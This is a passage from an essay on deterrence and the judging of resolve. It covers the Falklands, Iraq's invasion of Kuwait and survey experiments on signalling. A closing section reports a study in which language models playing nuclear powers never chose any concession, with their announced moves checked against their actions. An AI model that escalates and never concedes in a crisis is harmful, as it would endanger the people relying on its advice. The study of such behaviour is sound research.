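Owen had taken part in an earlier attempt to protect the islands. In November 1977, with relations tense and talks due the next month, the Labour government sent a nuclear-powered submarine to the waters around the Falklands and stationed two frigates about a thousand miles away. The stated aim was to have a force that could, if necessary, convince the Argentines that they would meet resistance. Ministers agreed to keep the deployment secret. The talks went reasonably well, and the ships came home. Franks and colleagues found no evidence that Argentina ever learned of them.

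It is unclear whether this deployment, which people have since cited as a case of successful deterrence, deterred Argentina, because a submarine can deter only a government that knows or suspects it is there. James Callaghan, the prime minister at the time, wrote in his memoirs that he had told the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, about the plan and hoped that some word of it would reach the Argentine forces. The deployment was a private threat only if word reached them. Otherwise it had no effect on Argentine thinking and was insurance, which Britain could use to answer a small attack or reveal in a crisis. Argentina's restraint that winter does not show that the force worked, because British intelligence had thought an invasion unlikely in any case.

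Ministers had considered a more flexible approach in February 1977. A junior minister, Ted Rowlands, went to Buenos Aires knowing a group of British warships would be in the Atlantic. He could seek permission to mention them if the Argentines threatened force, but he decided he did not need to.

The Argentines knew that Britain had done little about Southern Thule, but because the submarine had been kept secret, they judged British resolve without some of the best evidence for it. On 5 March 1982 officials told Carrington what the previous government had done. He asked whether the Argentines had known, was told that they had not, and did not pursue the matter. A deterrent force would have had to sail by about that day to arrive before the invasion.

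Carrington later said he had feared that news of any ships being sent would leak and wreck the talks. The Ministry of Defence had warned in 1981 that deterring a full invasion would take an aircraft carrier and at least four other warships, and that sending them might provoke the attack. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, complained on 1 April 1982 about press reports of British ships moving south. Argentina's fleet was already at sea with troops on board, so the reports were probably more a pretext for the invasion than a cause of it.

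### Galtieri's reception in Washington

Under President Jimmy Carter, the United States had criticized Argentina's human rights record, but Reagan's administration wanted an anti-communist partner. According to Providence (2017), Argentina was already helping the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. During 1981 the head of the US Army, the US ambassador to the United Nations and Reagan's envoy Vernon Walters all visited Buenos Aires. Galtieri, then army commander, went to the United States twice.

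Galtieri's second trip, in November, made the front pages in Argentina. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, and Richard Allen, the national security adviser, praised him after a lunch at the Argentine embassy. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Argentina*, Allen told the press that he found Galtieri a "majestic presence". Argentine columnists reported that Washington had given Galtieri conditions for better relations, including support for intervention in Central America.

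In a telegram of 10 November, the US State Department's *Galtieri Trip to U.S. Gets Major Attention* (1981), the American ambassador in Buenos Aires reported that editors and politicians took the warm reception as evidence of how Washington felt about Galtieri, and concluded that it would favour his becoming president. The telegram does not mention the Falklands. To conclude from the lunch that the United States would tolerate an invasion, an Argentine had to make a further inference, for which there was even less evidence.

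As in the earlier example of the friendly rival, Washington would probably have given Galtieri the same lunch even if it were going to side with Britain in a war. The administration wanted his help in Central America, and the State Department's official historians describe the Falklands dispute as of "peripheral interest" to it before the spring of 1982. The reception was good evidence that the Americans wanted something from Argentina, but almost no evidence of what they would do if Argentina attacked their closest ally.

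The best chance to correct this misreading came in March. Richard Luce, a British minister, had just finished difficult talks with the Argentines in New York. He asked Thomas Enders, the American official responsible for Latin America, to encourage them to "keep things cool". Enders was in Buenos Aires from 6 to 8 March and met Galtieri. The American embassy there told the British that Enders had not specifically given this advice. Enders said that he had raised the dispute with Costa Méndez and in public. He left with the impression that the Argentines were not about to do anything drastic. Even by his own account, he did not tell them how the United States would respond if they did.

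### Two mistakes in Buenos Aires

On 2 June 1982, with British troops close to retaking the islands' capital, Galtieri gave an interview to the Italian journalist Oriana Fallaci. She suggested that he had miscalculated about both Britain and the United States. The Argentine state archive has published the text as *Entrevista de la periodista italiana Oriana Fallaci al general Leopoldo Fortunato Galtieri* (Fallaci, 1982).

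Galtieri said that he had considered a British military response barely possible and "totally improbable". He could not see why a country in the heart of Europe should care so much about distant islands that served none of its national interests. So he had judged Britain's resolve by the material value of the islands. He was effectively a defeated leader and had an obvious reason to call the British reaction unreasonable, but Argentina's military plans support his account.

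Six senior Argentine officers, including General Benjamín Rattenbach, examined those plans in an official inquiry (Comisión de Análisis y Evaluación, republished 2007). Under the campaign plan, the landing force would leave five days after the invasion. Argentina meant to occupy the islands in order to negotiate, and nobody had properly planned to defend them against a British fleet. The three officers who prepared the operation warned the junta that Britain might react, but strict secrecy kept them from consulting the usual experts. Their directive was also supposed to include an assessment of the international situation, but in its place was a note that the foreign minister would provide one when the commanders thought it necessary. Asked later about a massive British response, the leading military and civilian figures agreed that they had thought it almost impossible.

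Costa Méndez may have encouraged them. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Walters, 1982) records a retired Argentine general telling Vernon Walters in May that the foreign minister had claimed to understand the British and had promised the commanders that Britain would not fight for the islands. The general had this at second hand and spoke for army officers who hoped to remove the junta, so his account proves little. In an interview that MercoPress (2007) published, Costa Méndez said the invasion was "meant only to force negotiations", and that Galtieri twice decided to withdraw and twice changed his mind. The inquiry found that by 3 April the junta had instead decided to reinforce the islands. Cheering crowds had prompted Galtieri to make public promises that left him little room to bargain but came too late to deter anyone.

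Galtieri misjudged the United States in a different way. He told Fallaci that he had never expected American approval or support, but had been sure of balance and neutrality. When Washington sided with Britain, he felt betrayed. Fallaci pointed out that a betrayal requires a promise. Galtieri could name none, and said only that a mediator has a duty to treat both sides equally. She asked whether he had told Walters about the invasion in advance. He said that neither he nor anyone in his government had. If the Americans had known, he added, "we would never have reached 2 April".

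This last remark shows that Galtieri thought the Americans would have stopped him if they had found out, so he can't have believed that they approved. He was counting on them to accept the invasion once it had happened. He also had a strong reason not to ask how they would react, because the question would have revealed the plan.

Reagan telephoned Galtieri on the night of 1 April, after the British had asked him to intervene. Galtieri at first refused the call. According to the account that reached London the next day, Reagan then urged him forcefully not to attack, told him that the British would treat an attack as a cause for war, and made clear how it would affect relations with the United States. Galtieri turned down an offer to send Vice-President Bush to Buenos Aires. Providence interprets the call as the appeal of a neutral broker who made no threats. The exact words may be lost,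 because the US State Department's *Prelude to the Conflict, May 1979–April 1, 1982* reports finding Reagan's talking points but no record of the conversation. According to a passage of the Argentine inquiry that the Centro Naval quotes, Argentina had precise confirmation from 1 April that the Americans would back Britain in a war. By that evening, though, the junta had given its orders, and calling the fleet back would have been humiliating.

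That night Reagan wrote to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that the United States was neutral on who owned the islands but would not be neutral on "Argentine use of military force". An Argentine who had heard only the part about ownership could easily have supposed that the United States would also stay neutral if Argentina used force.

Galtieri's expectation about the United States was also correct for four weeks. Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, shuttled between London and Buenos Aires as a mediator, and Washington did not openly side with Britain until 30 April, though the Pentagon was already quietly helping the British. Staying neutral between two friends is much harder in a war than in a diplomatic quarrel, so if Britain had not fought, as Galtieri expected, he would probably have been right about the United States too. His main mistake was therefore misreading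 Britain, and American friendliness had little to do with that.

Franks and colleagues conclude that Britain did warn Argentina. Luce told Parliament on 23 March that any British government had a duty to defend the islanders "to the best of their ability", and the ambassador repeated the commitment two days later, with South Georgia, another disputed island, mainly in mind. Neither said that Britain would send a fleet to retake the Falklands, because Britain had not decided to. Thatcher told their committee that on 31 March she could say only that Britain would not acquiesce, because her military chiefs had not yet advised her collectively on whether recapture was feasible and the Cabinet had not approved it. The Cabinet agreed to send the task force on the evening of 2 April, after the Argentines had landed. As with China in October 1950, the attacker's move helped to produce the resolve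 that the attacker had not found beforehand.

### Saddam Hussein and April Glaspie

Iraq ended its eight-year war with Iran in 1988 heavily in debt, partly to Kuwait. In July 1990 Saddam accused Kuwait of driving down oil prices by overproducing and of drilling at a slant into an Iraqi field. He also moved troops to the border. The United States had helped him against Iran, and Bush still hoped that trade and diplomacy would moderate him.

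On 24 July, the United States sent two refuelling aircraft to the United Arab Emirates, which Iraq had also threatened, and put warships to sea in a rare exercise with Gulf states, according to a chronology released by the US Department of Defense (1996). The next day Saddam summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie. American diplomats who later defended her to ADST (2016), an oral history project, said she had no specific instructions for the meeting.

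Two records of the meeting exist. The Iraqi government released what it called a transcript, and The New York Times published parts of it that September in *Excerpts From Iraqi Document on Meeting with U.S. Envoy* (1990), using a translation by ABC News. The State Department declined to comment on the document's accuracy. The other record is the cable Glaspie sent to Washington. It became famous when WikiLeaks published it in 2011, although the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Gulf War* lists it as declassified in 1998.

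The two records largely agree on how the meeting went. Saddam did most of the talking. He said Iraq wanted friendship, but he questioned whether the United States did. In a passage of the cable that the World Socialist Web Site (2011) quotes, he spoke of Iraq's enormous casualties in the war with Iran. He complained that Iraq's people were now poor while rich Kuwait ignored the agreed limits on oil production. He also objected to the exercise with the Emirates, which he thought would encourage the Gulf states to refuse a settlement. If the United States publicly humiliated Iraq, he said, Iraq would have to respond, even if the response was self-destructive.

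Glaspie replied that Bush had instructed her to broaden and deepen relations with Iraq. The Iraqi document quotes her as saying "we have no opinion on the Arab-Arab conflicts", including the border dispute with Kuwait. Her cable confirms the substance of this. She told Saddam that she had served in Kuwait twenty years earlier and that the United States had taken no position on such matters then either. She then asked whether it was not reasonable for Americans to be concerned when Iraq's leaders were publicly describing Kuwait's conduct as a form of aggression and sending troops to the border. Saddam left to take a call from Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. When he returned, he said that Iraq and Kuwait would hold talks and that he had promised Mubarak nothing serious would happen before them.

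The two records disagree on how firmly Glaspie spoke. She wrote in her cable that she had made clear the United States could never excuse settling disputes by anything but peaceful means. The published Iraqi excerpts contain no statement that plain. In March 1991 she told senators that she had repeatedly warned Saddam the United States would defend its vital interests and its friends in the Gulf, but she had reported no such warning at the time. The American Journalism Review compares the records on a minor point, whether she had criticized an American television interviewer to please Saddam. She denied it to the senators, but her cable supports the Iraqi version. The Iraqis may have trimmed their document, but it was probably closer to the truth than she later suggested.

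Informed Comment (2011) argues that the cable exonerates her. The cable does show that she didn't approve an invasion, because she objected to force and asked what the troops were for. However, she didn't tell Saddam what would happen to him if he used them.

### What else Baghdad heard that week

The naval exercise was the only signal that week in which the United States committed any resources. It showed that the United States would move forces in response to Iraqi threats, and Saddam's complaint shows that he noticed. But the exercise was small, and the aircraft went to the Emirates. A cautious Iraqi might have concluded that the United States would also protect Kuwait, while an optimistic one could have pointed out that it had sent nothing there, even with an Iraqi army on Kuwait's border.

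Also on 24 July, a reporter asked the State Department's spokeswoman, Margaret Tutwiler, whether the United States had agreed to defend Kuwait. She answered that it had no defence treaties with Kuwait and no "special defense or security commitments" to it (MERIP 1991). In the same briefing, she added that the United States remained committed to supporting the self-defence of its friends in the Gulf. On 31 July John Kelly, the assistant secretary of state for the region, testified before a House subcommittee, whose chairman, Lee Hamilton, asked what the United States would do if Iraq crossed the border. Kelly declined to answer a hypothetical question, then confirmed that no treaty obliged the United States to send troops. One diplomat told ADST that the testimony spread around the world very quickly. Iraq invaded two days later, and Hamilton then accused the administration of having invited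 the invasion.

Tutwiler and Kelly said that the United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait, a fact Baghdad could have looked up. A treaty would have been good evidence that the United States would fight, since governments sign few of them and face consequences for breaking them. The absence of one was much weaker evidence that it wouldn't. The United States had no defence treaty with South Korea in June 1950, yet it fought for the country within days. Baghdad could learn little from Kelly's refusal to answer the hypothetical question, because officials of every government refuse such questions. The two statements had their effect because Baghdad heard them together, with no statement of American interests strong enough to outweigh them.

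On 28 July Bush replied to Saddam's message. He welcomed the coming talks between Iraq and Kuwait, said that threats of force were not the way to settle differences, and repeated that his administration wanted better relations with Iraq. He also said that the United States would go on supporting its other friends in the region. Some Pentagon officials thought the message too weak and tried to delay it. From the message alone, Saddam could learn that Bush disliked force, which he already knew, and that relations were not yet at risk. The message was mild partly because Saddam had just promised that nothing would happen before the talks, and so appeared to have backed down.

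Taken together, these statements should have left an Iraqi adviser unsure. They suggested that the United States did not care where the border ran and had no legal duty to Kuwait, but not that it would let Iraq take over the whole country and its oil, which neither side had discussed. CounterPunch (2011) notes that Saddam, though notorious for exaggerated threats, threatened too little in the conversation the cable records, because he never indicated that he might annex Kuwait. Almost everyone thought the troops were a heavy-handed way to extract money and perhaps some territory.

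### Whether a clear warning would have stopped Saddam

Recordings and minutes of Saddam's private meetings, which historians gained access to after the American invasion of 2003, suggest that he thought Washington was his enemy. This weakens the usual criticism of Glaspie, which assumes that he believed her. *Conspiring Bastards* (Hal Brands and David Palkki, 2012) uses these records to trace much of his distrust to the Iran-Contra affair of 1986, when he learned that the United States had been secretly selling arms to Iran while professing to help Iraq. By 1990 he also suspected that the United States was influencing Kuwait's oil policy. He was therefore more likely to see a friendly ambassador as part of a deception than as a sign of consent.

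Tariq Aziz, the Iraqi foreign minister, attended the meeting and later told the American broadcaster PBS much the same. He said that Glaspie had made the routine comments of a diplomat without instructions, and that it would have been foolish to expect the Americans to welcome an Iraqi move into Kuwait. Pride may have shaped his account, since a government that has lost a war would rather look defiant than gullible. But he did not claim that Glaspie had given permission, which would have been an easier excuse and would have embarrassed Washington.

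If Saddam already expected American hostility, a sterner warning from Glaspie might have changed nothing, or it might have confirmed his belief in a plot and led him to invade sooner. Jervis's spiral model predicts the second reaction. Saddam's conduct after the invasion is further evidence that a warning might not have worked. By January 1991 he faced about half a million American troops and a public deadline from the United Nations, and he still did not leave Kuwait.

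A warning might still have deterred Saddam. It is usually easier to stop a leader from taking something than to make him give it back publicly, so his refusal to withdraw in January 1991 is only weak evidence of how he would have responded to a warning in July 1990. He could also have believed that the United States was hostile without believing that it would fight. In the Iraqi document, he tells Glaspie that American society cannot accept 10,000 dead in one battle. If he thought the Americans were malicious but unwilling to take casualties, their tone would have mattered much less to him than their willingness to fight. He had complained about two refuelling aircraft, so an American brigade in Kuwait might have made him reconsider.

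Sending a brigade was not an option, however, because Kuwait had not asked for one and Arab leaders were advising Washington to keep quiet while they mediated. Glaspie's critics wanted her to say something stronger, but that would have been a nonbinding statement to a listener who already distrusted the speaker. It would have been worth saying, since it would have done no harm and might have worked. But it probably would not have saved Kuwait, and it is even less likely that what she did say caused the invasion.

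### Silence as an answer

The two cases share a pattern. A government planning to seize territory wants to know how a powerful friend will respond. It cannot ask without revealing the plan, so it looks for the answer in whatever the friend says. The friend is thinking about something else, such as Central America or the balance of power against Iran. When asked about the dispute, it says that it takes no side on who owns the islands or where the border should run. The government planning the seizure can then take this as a sign that its friend will also stay neutral if the dispute is settled by force.

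The friendly state usually does not realize that its friendliness is being taken for consent. Franks and colleagues found that British officials expected Argentina to escalate in stages, first cutting the islands' air service and supplies, then going to the United Nations, and using force only later in the year. Argentina had made threats for so long without acting on them that the new ones seemed no different. American officials in 1990 likewise expected Saddam to bargain. People seldom warn a rival against something they do not expect it to do, particularly when the warning might damage a useful relationship.

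A simple calculation shows that such a silence is weak evidence of consent. Suppose that a friendly state that opposes the attack has a 10% chance of seeing it coming, and a 90% chance of objecting if it does. Of 100 such states, 10 will see the attack coming and 9 will object, so 91 will say nothing. A state that does not mind the attack will say nothing either. An attacker that starts with a 50% estimate that its friend will acquiesce should therefore raise it to only about 52% when the friend is silent. If the attacker forgets that its friend may not have seen the attack coming, it will assume that only 10 of the 100 would stay silent and raise its estimate to about 91%.

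The better an attacker hides its plan, the less it can learn from its friend's silence. Galtieri told nobody in Washington and then felt sure of American neutrality. Saddam reassured Glaspie and Mubarak, which was partly why Bush sent a soft message three days later. A leader who believes the other side has excellent intelligence is especially likely to mistake silence for consent, because he assumes that his friend knows the plan and has chosen not to object. *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict* (2011), by Stephen Dyson and Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraq's weapons after 2003, describes Saddam as a leader of this kind, who assumed that Washington understood far more about Iraq than it did. This is the best reason to think that American silence had some influence on him, even though he distrusted what Americans said.

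Galtieri, who decided to invade the Falklands, said directly that he had counted on American neutrality. But inferring this from American friendliness was only a contributing error, and his larger mistake was about Britain, which had been quarrelling with him for months. The claim that Iraq took American friendliness for consent comes mostly from Americans looking back, and the captured records are evidence against it. A government can therefore use the pattern to consider what its friendly behaviour might lead a rival to believe, whether at a chancery lunch or at the warm US-China summits of 2026, but not to show that the rival actually believed it.

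A friendly state can remedy this by saying separately, even if it isn't asked, what it thinks of the dispute and how it would respond to force. Reagan made this distinction clearly in his message to Thatcher, but he sent it on the night of the invasion, and she needed to hear it less than Argentina's leaders did.

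## What studies show about how people judge resolve

In Korea, the Falklands and Kuwait, officials weighed speeches, troop movements and old memories at once, so it is hard to tell which of these shaped their estimates of resolve. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing government archives and by running experiments that change one fact about a rival at a time. The people they studied mostly considered sensible things, such as a rival's power and what it had at stake. But costly signals, which should be the best evidence, often failed to persuade the people who most needed persuading.

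### Leaders and intelligence agencies

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares what leaders and intelligence agencies treated as evidence of an adversary's intentions. She reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed former officials to study British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. By intentions she meant long-term aims, such as whether a state wanted to expand or was content with what it had. That is a broader question than whether it would fight over a particular act.

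Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations. The first is that observers respond to costly signals, such as signing a binding treaty or leaving a foreign war, as in the signalling models. The second is that observers infer aims from military power, so they respond when an arsenal grows or shrinks. The third is her own, which she calls selective attention. It holds that leaders respond to vivid information and to information they consider revealing based on their own theories, while intelligence agencies respond to what they are best at measuring. In each case she checked when assessments changed and what evidence officials cited for the change.

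Two of the cases should have favoured the other explanations. Germany's forces began the 1930s far weaker than Britain's and overtook them, so anyone who judged aims by arsenals had ample evidence. In the late 1980s, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of concessions that required great sacrifices, so anyone who judged aims by actions had ample evidence too. Yarhi-Milo still found strong support for selective attention and only mixed support for the alternatives.

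Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, is a well-known example of a leader who trusted a personal impression. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon", despite the hardness in his face. Hitler had good reason to give that impression whether or not he meant to keep his word, so it should hardly have changed Chamberlain's estimate of whether he would.

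Two people can interpret the same costly act differently, as President Carter's advisers did when the Soviet Union intervened directly in Ethiopia in 1978. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw the intervention as part of a wider Soviet push, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, treated it largely as a local conflict. In June 1979 Moscow signed a treaty limiting each side to 2,250 strategic missiles and bombers, and six months later it invaded Afghanistan. Both acts were costly, but they suggested opposite intentions. Carter said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his presidency.

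Reagan's case is harder to interpret. He met Gorbachev five times, and in Moscow in 1988 he said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. But by then Gorbachev had also signed an arms treaty and begun to withdraw from Afghanistan. These concessions supported the same conclusion as Reagan's personal impression of him, so it is difficult to say how much each mattered.

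Intelligence agencies had practical reasons to count weapons. Armies live in garrisons and have to exercise, so analysts can track them from year to year and present the results as numbers. Analysts have no comparable method for measuring intentions. When a government asks about a rival's intentions, they tend to rely on their expertise in military capabilities. An agency that has spent years counting a rival's AI chips would be similarly tempted to infer the rival's intentions from those counts.

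Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whether these observers were right. She studied only observers who served Western democracies, because this kind of research is not possible in other governments' archives. Her findings are good evidence about how leaders in Washington and London have judged rivals, but much weaker evidence about leaders in Beijing.

### Public and private words over Berlin

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min studied the confrontation over West Berlin between 1958 and 1963, when the Soviet Union repeatedly pressed the Western powers to give up their position there. They applied statistical text analysis to more than 18,000 declassified documents and compared Soviet statements and actions with the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve.

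Actions influenced those assessments more than words did. Among words, private statements had more effect than public ones, which were noisier. This fits poorly with the idea that leaders gain credibility by making public commitments, which are harder to abandon than private ones. One explanation is that a private message has one intended reader, while a public speech has several audiences and a foreign official can't easily tell which parts are meant for him.

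Zhou Enlai's private warning in 1950 failed, but it reached Washington through an ambassador whom American officials distrusted. The Berlin result probably applies best to governments that talk to each other directly. It comes from real officials in a nuclear crisis, which is a large advantage over a survey, but it covers only one crisis between two governments that knew each other well.

### What makes a state look resolved

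Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, used a conjoint experiment to separate influences that occur together in historical records. American citizens read about a dispute between two unnamed countries and judged the countries' resolve. The researchers randomly and independently varied the countries' features, including their military power, stakes in the dispute, signals and conduct in past crises, so they could estimate how much each one changed people's judgements.

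All four of those features mattered a good deal, and Kertzer and his colleagues called their respondents "intuitive deterrence theorists". But respondents thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies. An influential theory predicts the opposite, because voters can punish an elected leader who makes a threat and then backs down. A group of elite decision-makers agreed with the public about democracies and interpreted costly signals in a similar way.

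Renshon, Yarhi-Milo and Kertzer returned to the question in *Democratic Reputations in Crises and War* (2023), using experiments with members of Israel's Knesset and six national samples from four democracies. Respondents thought democracies perform considerably better in wars than in the crises that precede them. Saddam Hussein's doubt that Americans would accept heavy casualties fits the lower opinion of democracies in crises. A democracy that others expect to fight well but hesitate beforehand will have trouble deterring anyone, even if it intends to act. However, all the respondents lived in democracies, so these experiments can't show whether Chinese officials have the same opinion.

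In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested how Knesset members respond to two costly signals, public commitments and sunk costs. Both changed the members' assessments of resolve, as they did the public's. But members differed in how credible they found the signals. These differences followed their general views on foreign policy, particularly their faith in military force, rather than their military or political experience.

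In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) used an experiment to study both senders and receivers, because a costly signal in a real crisis arrives alongside other events and its own effect is hard to isolate. He found a gap between senders and receivers. This matters because signalling models assume that both sides understand what the cost of a signal is supposed to prove. If only the sender does, it may send a costly signal and gain nothing. In later work on the four kinds of costly signal, Quek called the evidence for their effectiveness mixed and noted that policymakers who send them rarely cite the logic of sinking costs.

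These results are compatible because surveys make signals easy to recognize. A respondent usually reads about a signal in one clear sentence that states its cost, with little else to think about. China's build-up in Manchuria in 1950 was plainly costly, yet an American consul thought it was only for show. The Knesset experiment is therefore good evidence that politicians can understand a costly signal when they see it as one, but weaker evidence that they will notice it in time.

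### Hawks and doves

Reassurance is also difficult because people differ in what they already believe about the rival. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) used two survey experiments on the American public to study the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to revise their opinions were those who needed reassurance least, so Iran's costly signal made Americans' opinions diverge further.

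An example with invented figures shows how this can happen under Bayes' rule. Suppose a dove thinks there is a 60% chance that Iran's aims are peaceful, and a hawk thinks there is a 20% chance. Suppose both also think a peaceful Iran would accept inspections 80% of the time and a hostile Iran 20% of the time. If Iran then accepts inspections, the dove's estimate rises to 86% and the hawk's to 50%. The gap between them narrows from 40 points to 36.

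But the hawk may think that a hostile Iran would accept inspections 75% of the time, to escape sanctions and cheat later. His estimate then rises only from 20% to 21%, and the gap widens to 65 points. His arithmetic is correct, but he may have had good grounds for the 75%, or he may have chosen it because it let him keep his opinion. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun favour the second explanation, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

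People seem to believe hostile signals more readily than conciliatory ones. In Kim's *Quick on the Draw* (2022), a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, respondents found even a small mobilization credible as an aggressive act, but did not see the withdrawal of a large part of an army as conciliatory. If officials react the same way, two states that take turns threatening and reassuring each other will end up more hostile than they began, even if they sacrifice as much for each reassurance as for each threat.

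In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested the common suggestion that each side should try to see things as the other does. Members of the public in both China and the United States showed signs of the spiral that Jervis described, and the signs were stronger among the Chinese. Kertzer and his colleagues report that taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but often led to escalation rather than cooperation. This may be because someone who imagines being in Beijing's position can conclude either that Beijing is frightened or that it is preparing to strike.

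### How feelings about China affect estimates of its resolve

Most of these experiments use unnamed countries, about which respondents have no existing feelings. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, asked about China by name. They surveyed 13,051 people in 11 countries and territories around the Indo-Pacific, including Japan, India, Vietnam, Taiwan and Australia, between April and September 2022.

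Respondents imagined an accidental clash between their own country and China one year in the future. People on both sides have died, and a Chinese army unit demands to arrest the other side's commander. Both governments keep the standoff secret, while China privately threatens economic punishment and, if necessary, force. On average, respondents saw a 64.2% chance that China would use force even at the risk of war, and a 47.4% chance that it would eventually back down.

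Some of the differences between people's estimates fit deterrence theory. Those who considered China militarily strong put the chance that it would use force at 65.5%, compared with 59.8% among the rest. Estimates were also about four points higher in Singapore, Australia and New Zealand, which have less at stake than China because they have no claims in the disputed waters. An American alliance made no clear difference to the estimates.

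Respondents' feelings towards China, which they had earlier rated from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), mattered about as much as its perceived power.

| Average estimate that China will... | Cold (0–40) | Neutral (41–59) | Warm (60–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| use force | 68.1% | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| impose serious economic punishment | 66.8% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| eventually back down | 41.1% | 46.7% | 55.1% |

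Estimates of how likely China was to use force differed mainly between people who disliked China and everyone else. The warmer people felt toward China, the more likely they thought it was to back down. The survey can't show whether disliking China leads people to think it stubborn or the reverse. Chubb and colleagues point out that a state that succeeds in looking resolved may harden the opposition of the people it wants to compromise with.

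If leaders react as these respondents did, better relations could be dangerous, because they could lower each side's estimate of what the other would fight for without changing what it would actually fight for. Nobody has tested this on leaders. Galtieri misread others' friendliness as consent, but here leaders would be misled by their own goodwill.

### Whether backing down invites another challenge

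Scholars have argued for decades about whether remembering a rival's past behavior, as Argentina remembered Britain's over Southern Thule, generally affects a state's estimate of that rival's resolve. The question matters because governments have fought for places they cared little about in order to protect a reputation for resolve.

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argued that observers judge a threat by the current power and interests behind it. In the Berlin crisis, one of his examples, Khrushchev set deadlines for the Western powers and let them pass, but American officials kept taking his threats seriously because Soviet military power was growing. Jonathan Mercer had already questioned in 1996 whether reputations for resolve form at all.

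By contrast, Alex Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that states which back down in a militarized dispute are more likely to be challenged again later. This fits the view that reputation matters, but it could also happen because weak states both back down and attract challengers. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but only for weaknesses that researchers can measure, and a challenger may have noticed others.

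A single remark also rarely shows whether a leader judged an opponent's resolve by its reputation or by its military strength. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that the enemy leaders were "little worms" whom he had seen at Munich, where Britain and France had given way the year before. That sounds like a judgement from reputation, but in the same speech he went through British and French military weaknesses, which is the sort of reasoning Press describes.

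*Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports that scholars increasingly agree that reputations exist and attach to individual leaders as well as states. It argues that leaders can also gain a reputation through their choices at home. The experiment on unnamed countries supports the general view that reputations exist, since past conduct changed respondents' estimates. The Indo-Pacific survey does not support it, because people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines, where China has used force or seized territory, did not rate China as more likely to use force again than other respondents did. Respondents also rated economic punishment and force as almost equally likely, at 64.4% and 64.2%, although China has often used economic punishment in recent years and has not fought a major war for decades.

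The difference in design probably explains much of the disagreement between the experiment and the survey. In the experiment, people read about a country's record just before they judged it. In the survey, they had to remember the record and decide for themselves whether it was relevant. The survey also compared three countries with eight others, which is a crude test. A government has files and specialists, so its situation is probably somewhere between those of the two groups.

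Resolve is also hard to judge because a state can be resolved to do one thing and not another. During the 2012 standoff over Scarborough Shoal, a disputed atoll in the South China Sea, China conspicuously kept its navy away. But it put economic and political pressure on the Philippines, outlasted it for three months and took control of the shoal. An observer who asked only whether China would shoot would have called it cautious. Past conduct is probably more useful as evidence the more the new dispute resembles the old one in its stakes and in what the state would have to do. Both sides of the argument are therefore partly right, and letting a minor rule pass is weak evidence of how a state would respond to a threat to its survival.

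### From survey respondents to governments

Most of the experiments described here tested members of the public, not the officials who would have to judge whether a rival is bluffing. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer gathered 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and the public. He found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. A signal that makes the public see a rival as more resolved will therefore probably affect officials in the same way. The size of the effect may differ, since officials in a crisis also have secret intelligence and face a rival who is trying to fool them.

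Officials also rarely decide alone. Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues ran a large group experiment for *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025). Groups began with significantly higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, but changed their minds less when new information arrived, including costly signals. A high first estimate might protect a government from the mistake Washington made in 1950. But Washington's first estimate was low, and groups will be slower than individuals to correct a wrong estimate.

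Groups seem just as prone as individuals to several other biases that favour conflict, according to three more group experiments reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022). Diverse groups did no better than uniform ones. Haste may make matters worse. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue in *Shooting from the Hip* that quick, intuitive judgement favours standing firm and retaliating, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment under time pressure and the language of American officials during the Cold War.

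Advisers also influence a leader's decisions. Jost, Kertzer and two colleagues (2024) examined 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated the discussion, the more likely presidents were to choose conflict, even after accounting for the president's own leanings. Since hawks and doves interpret the same reassurance differently, a rival that wants to reassure Washington must consider whose interpretation will reach the president.

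### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models that have since been superseded (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, over 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose its action. Both sides moved at the same time. The announcements were not binding, so Payne could compare each one with the action that followed.

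The games show how AI models behave. They can only suggest ideas about human leaders, because the models learned from human writing, including the classic works on deterrence, and may be imitating it. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. This is an important difference from human leaders, who sometimes concede, as Khrushchev did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The findings would matter more directly if governments used such models to interpret a rival, and Payne notes that defence ministries are already exploring how AI could support decisions in a crisis.

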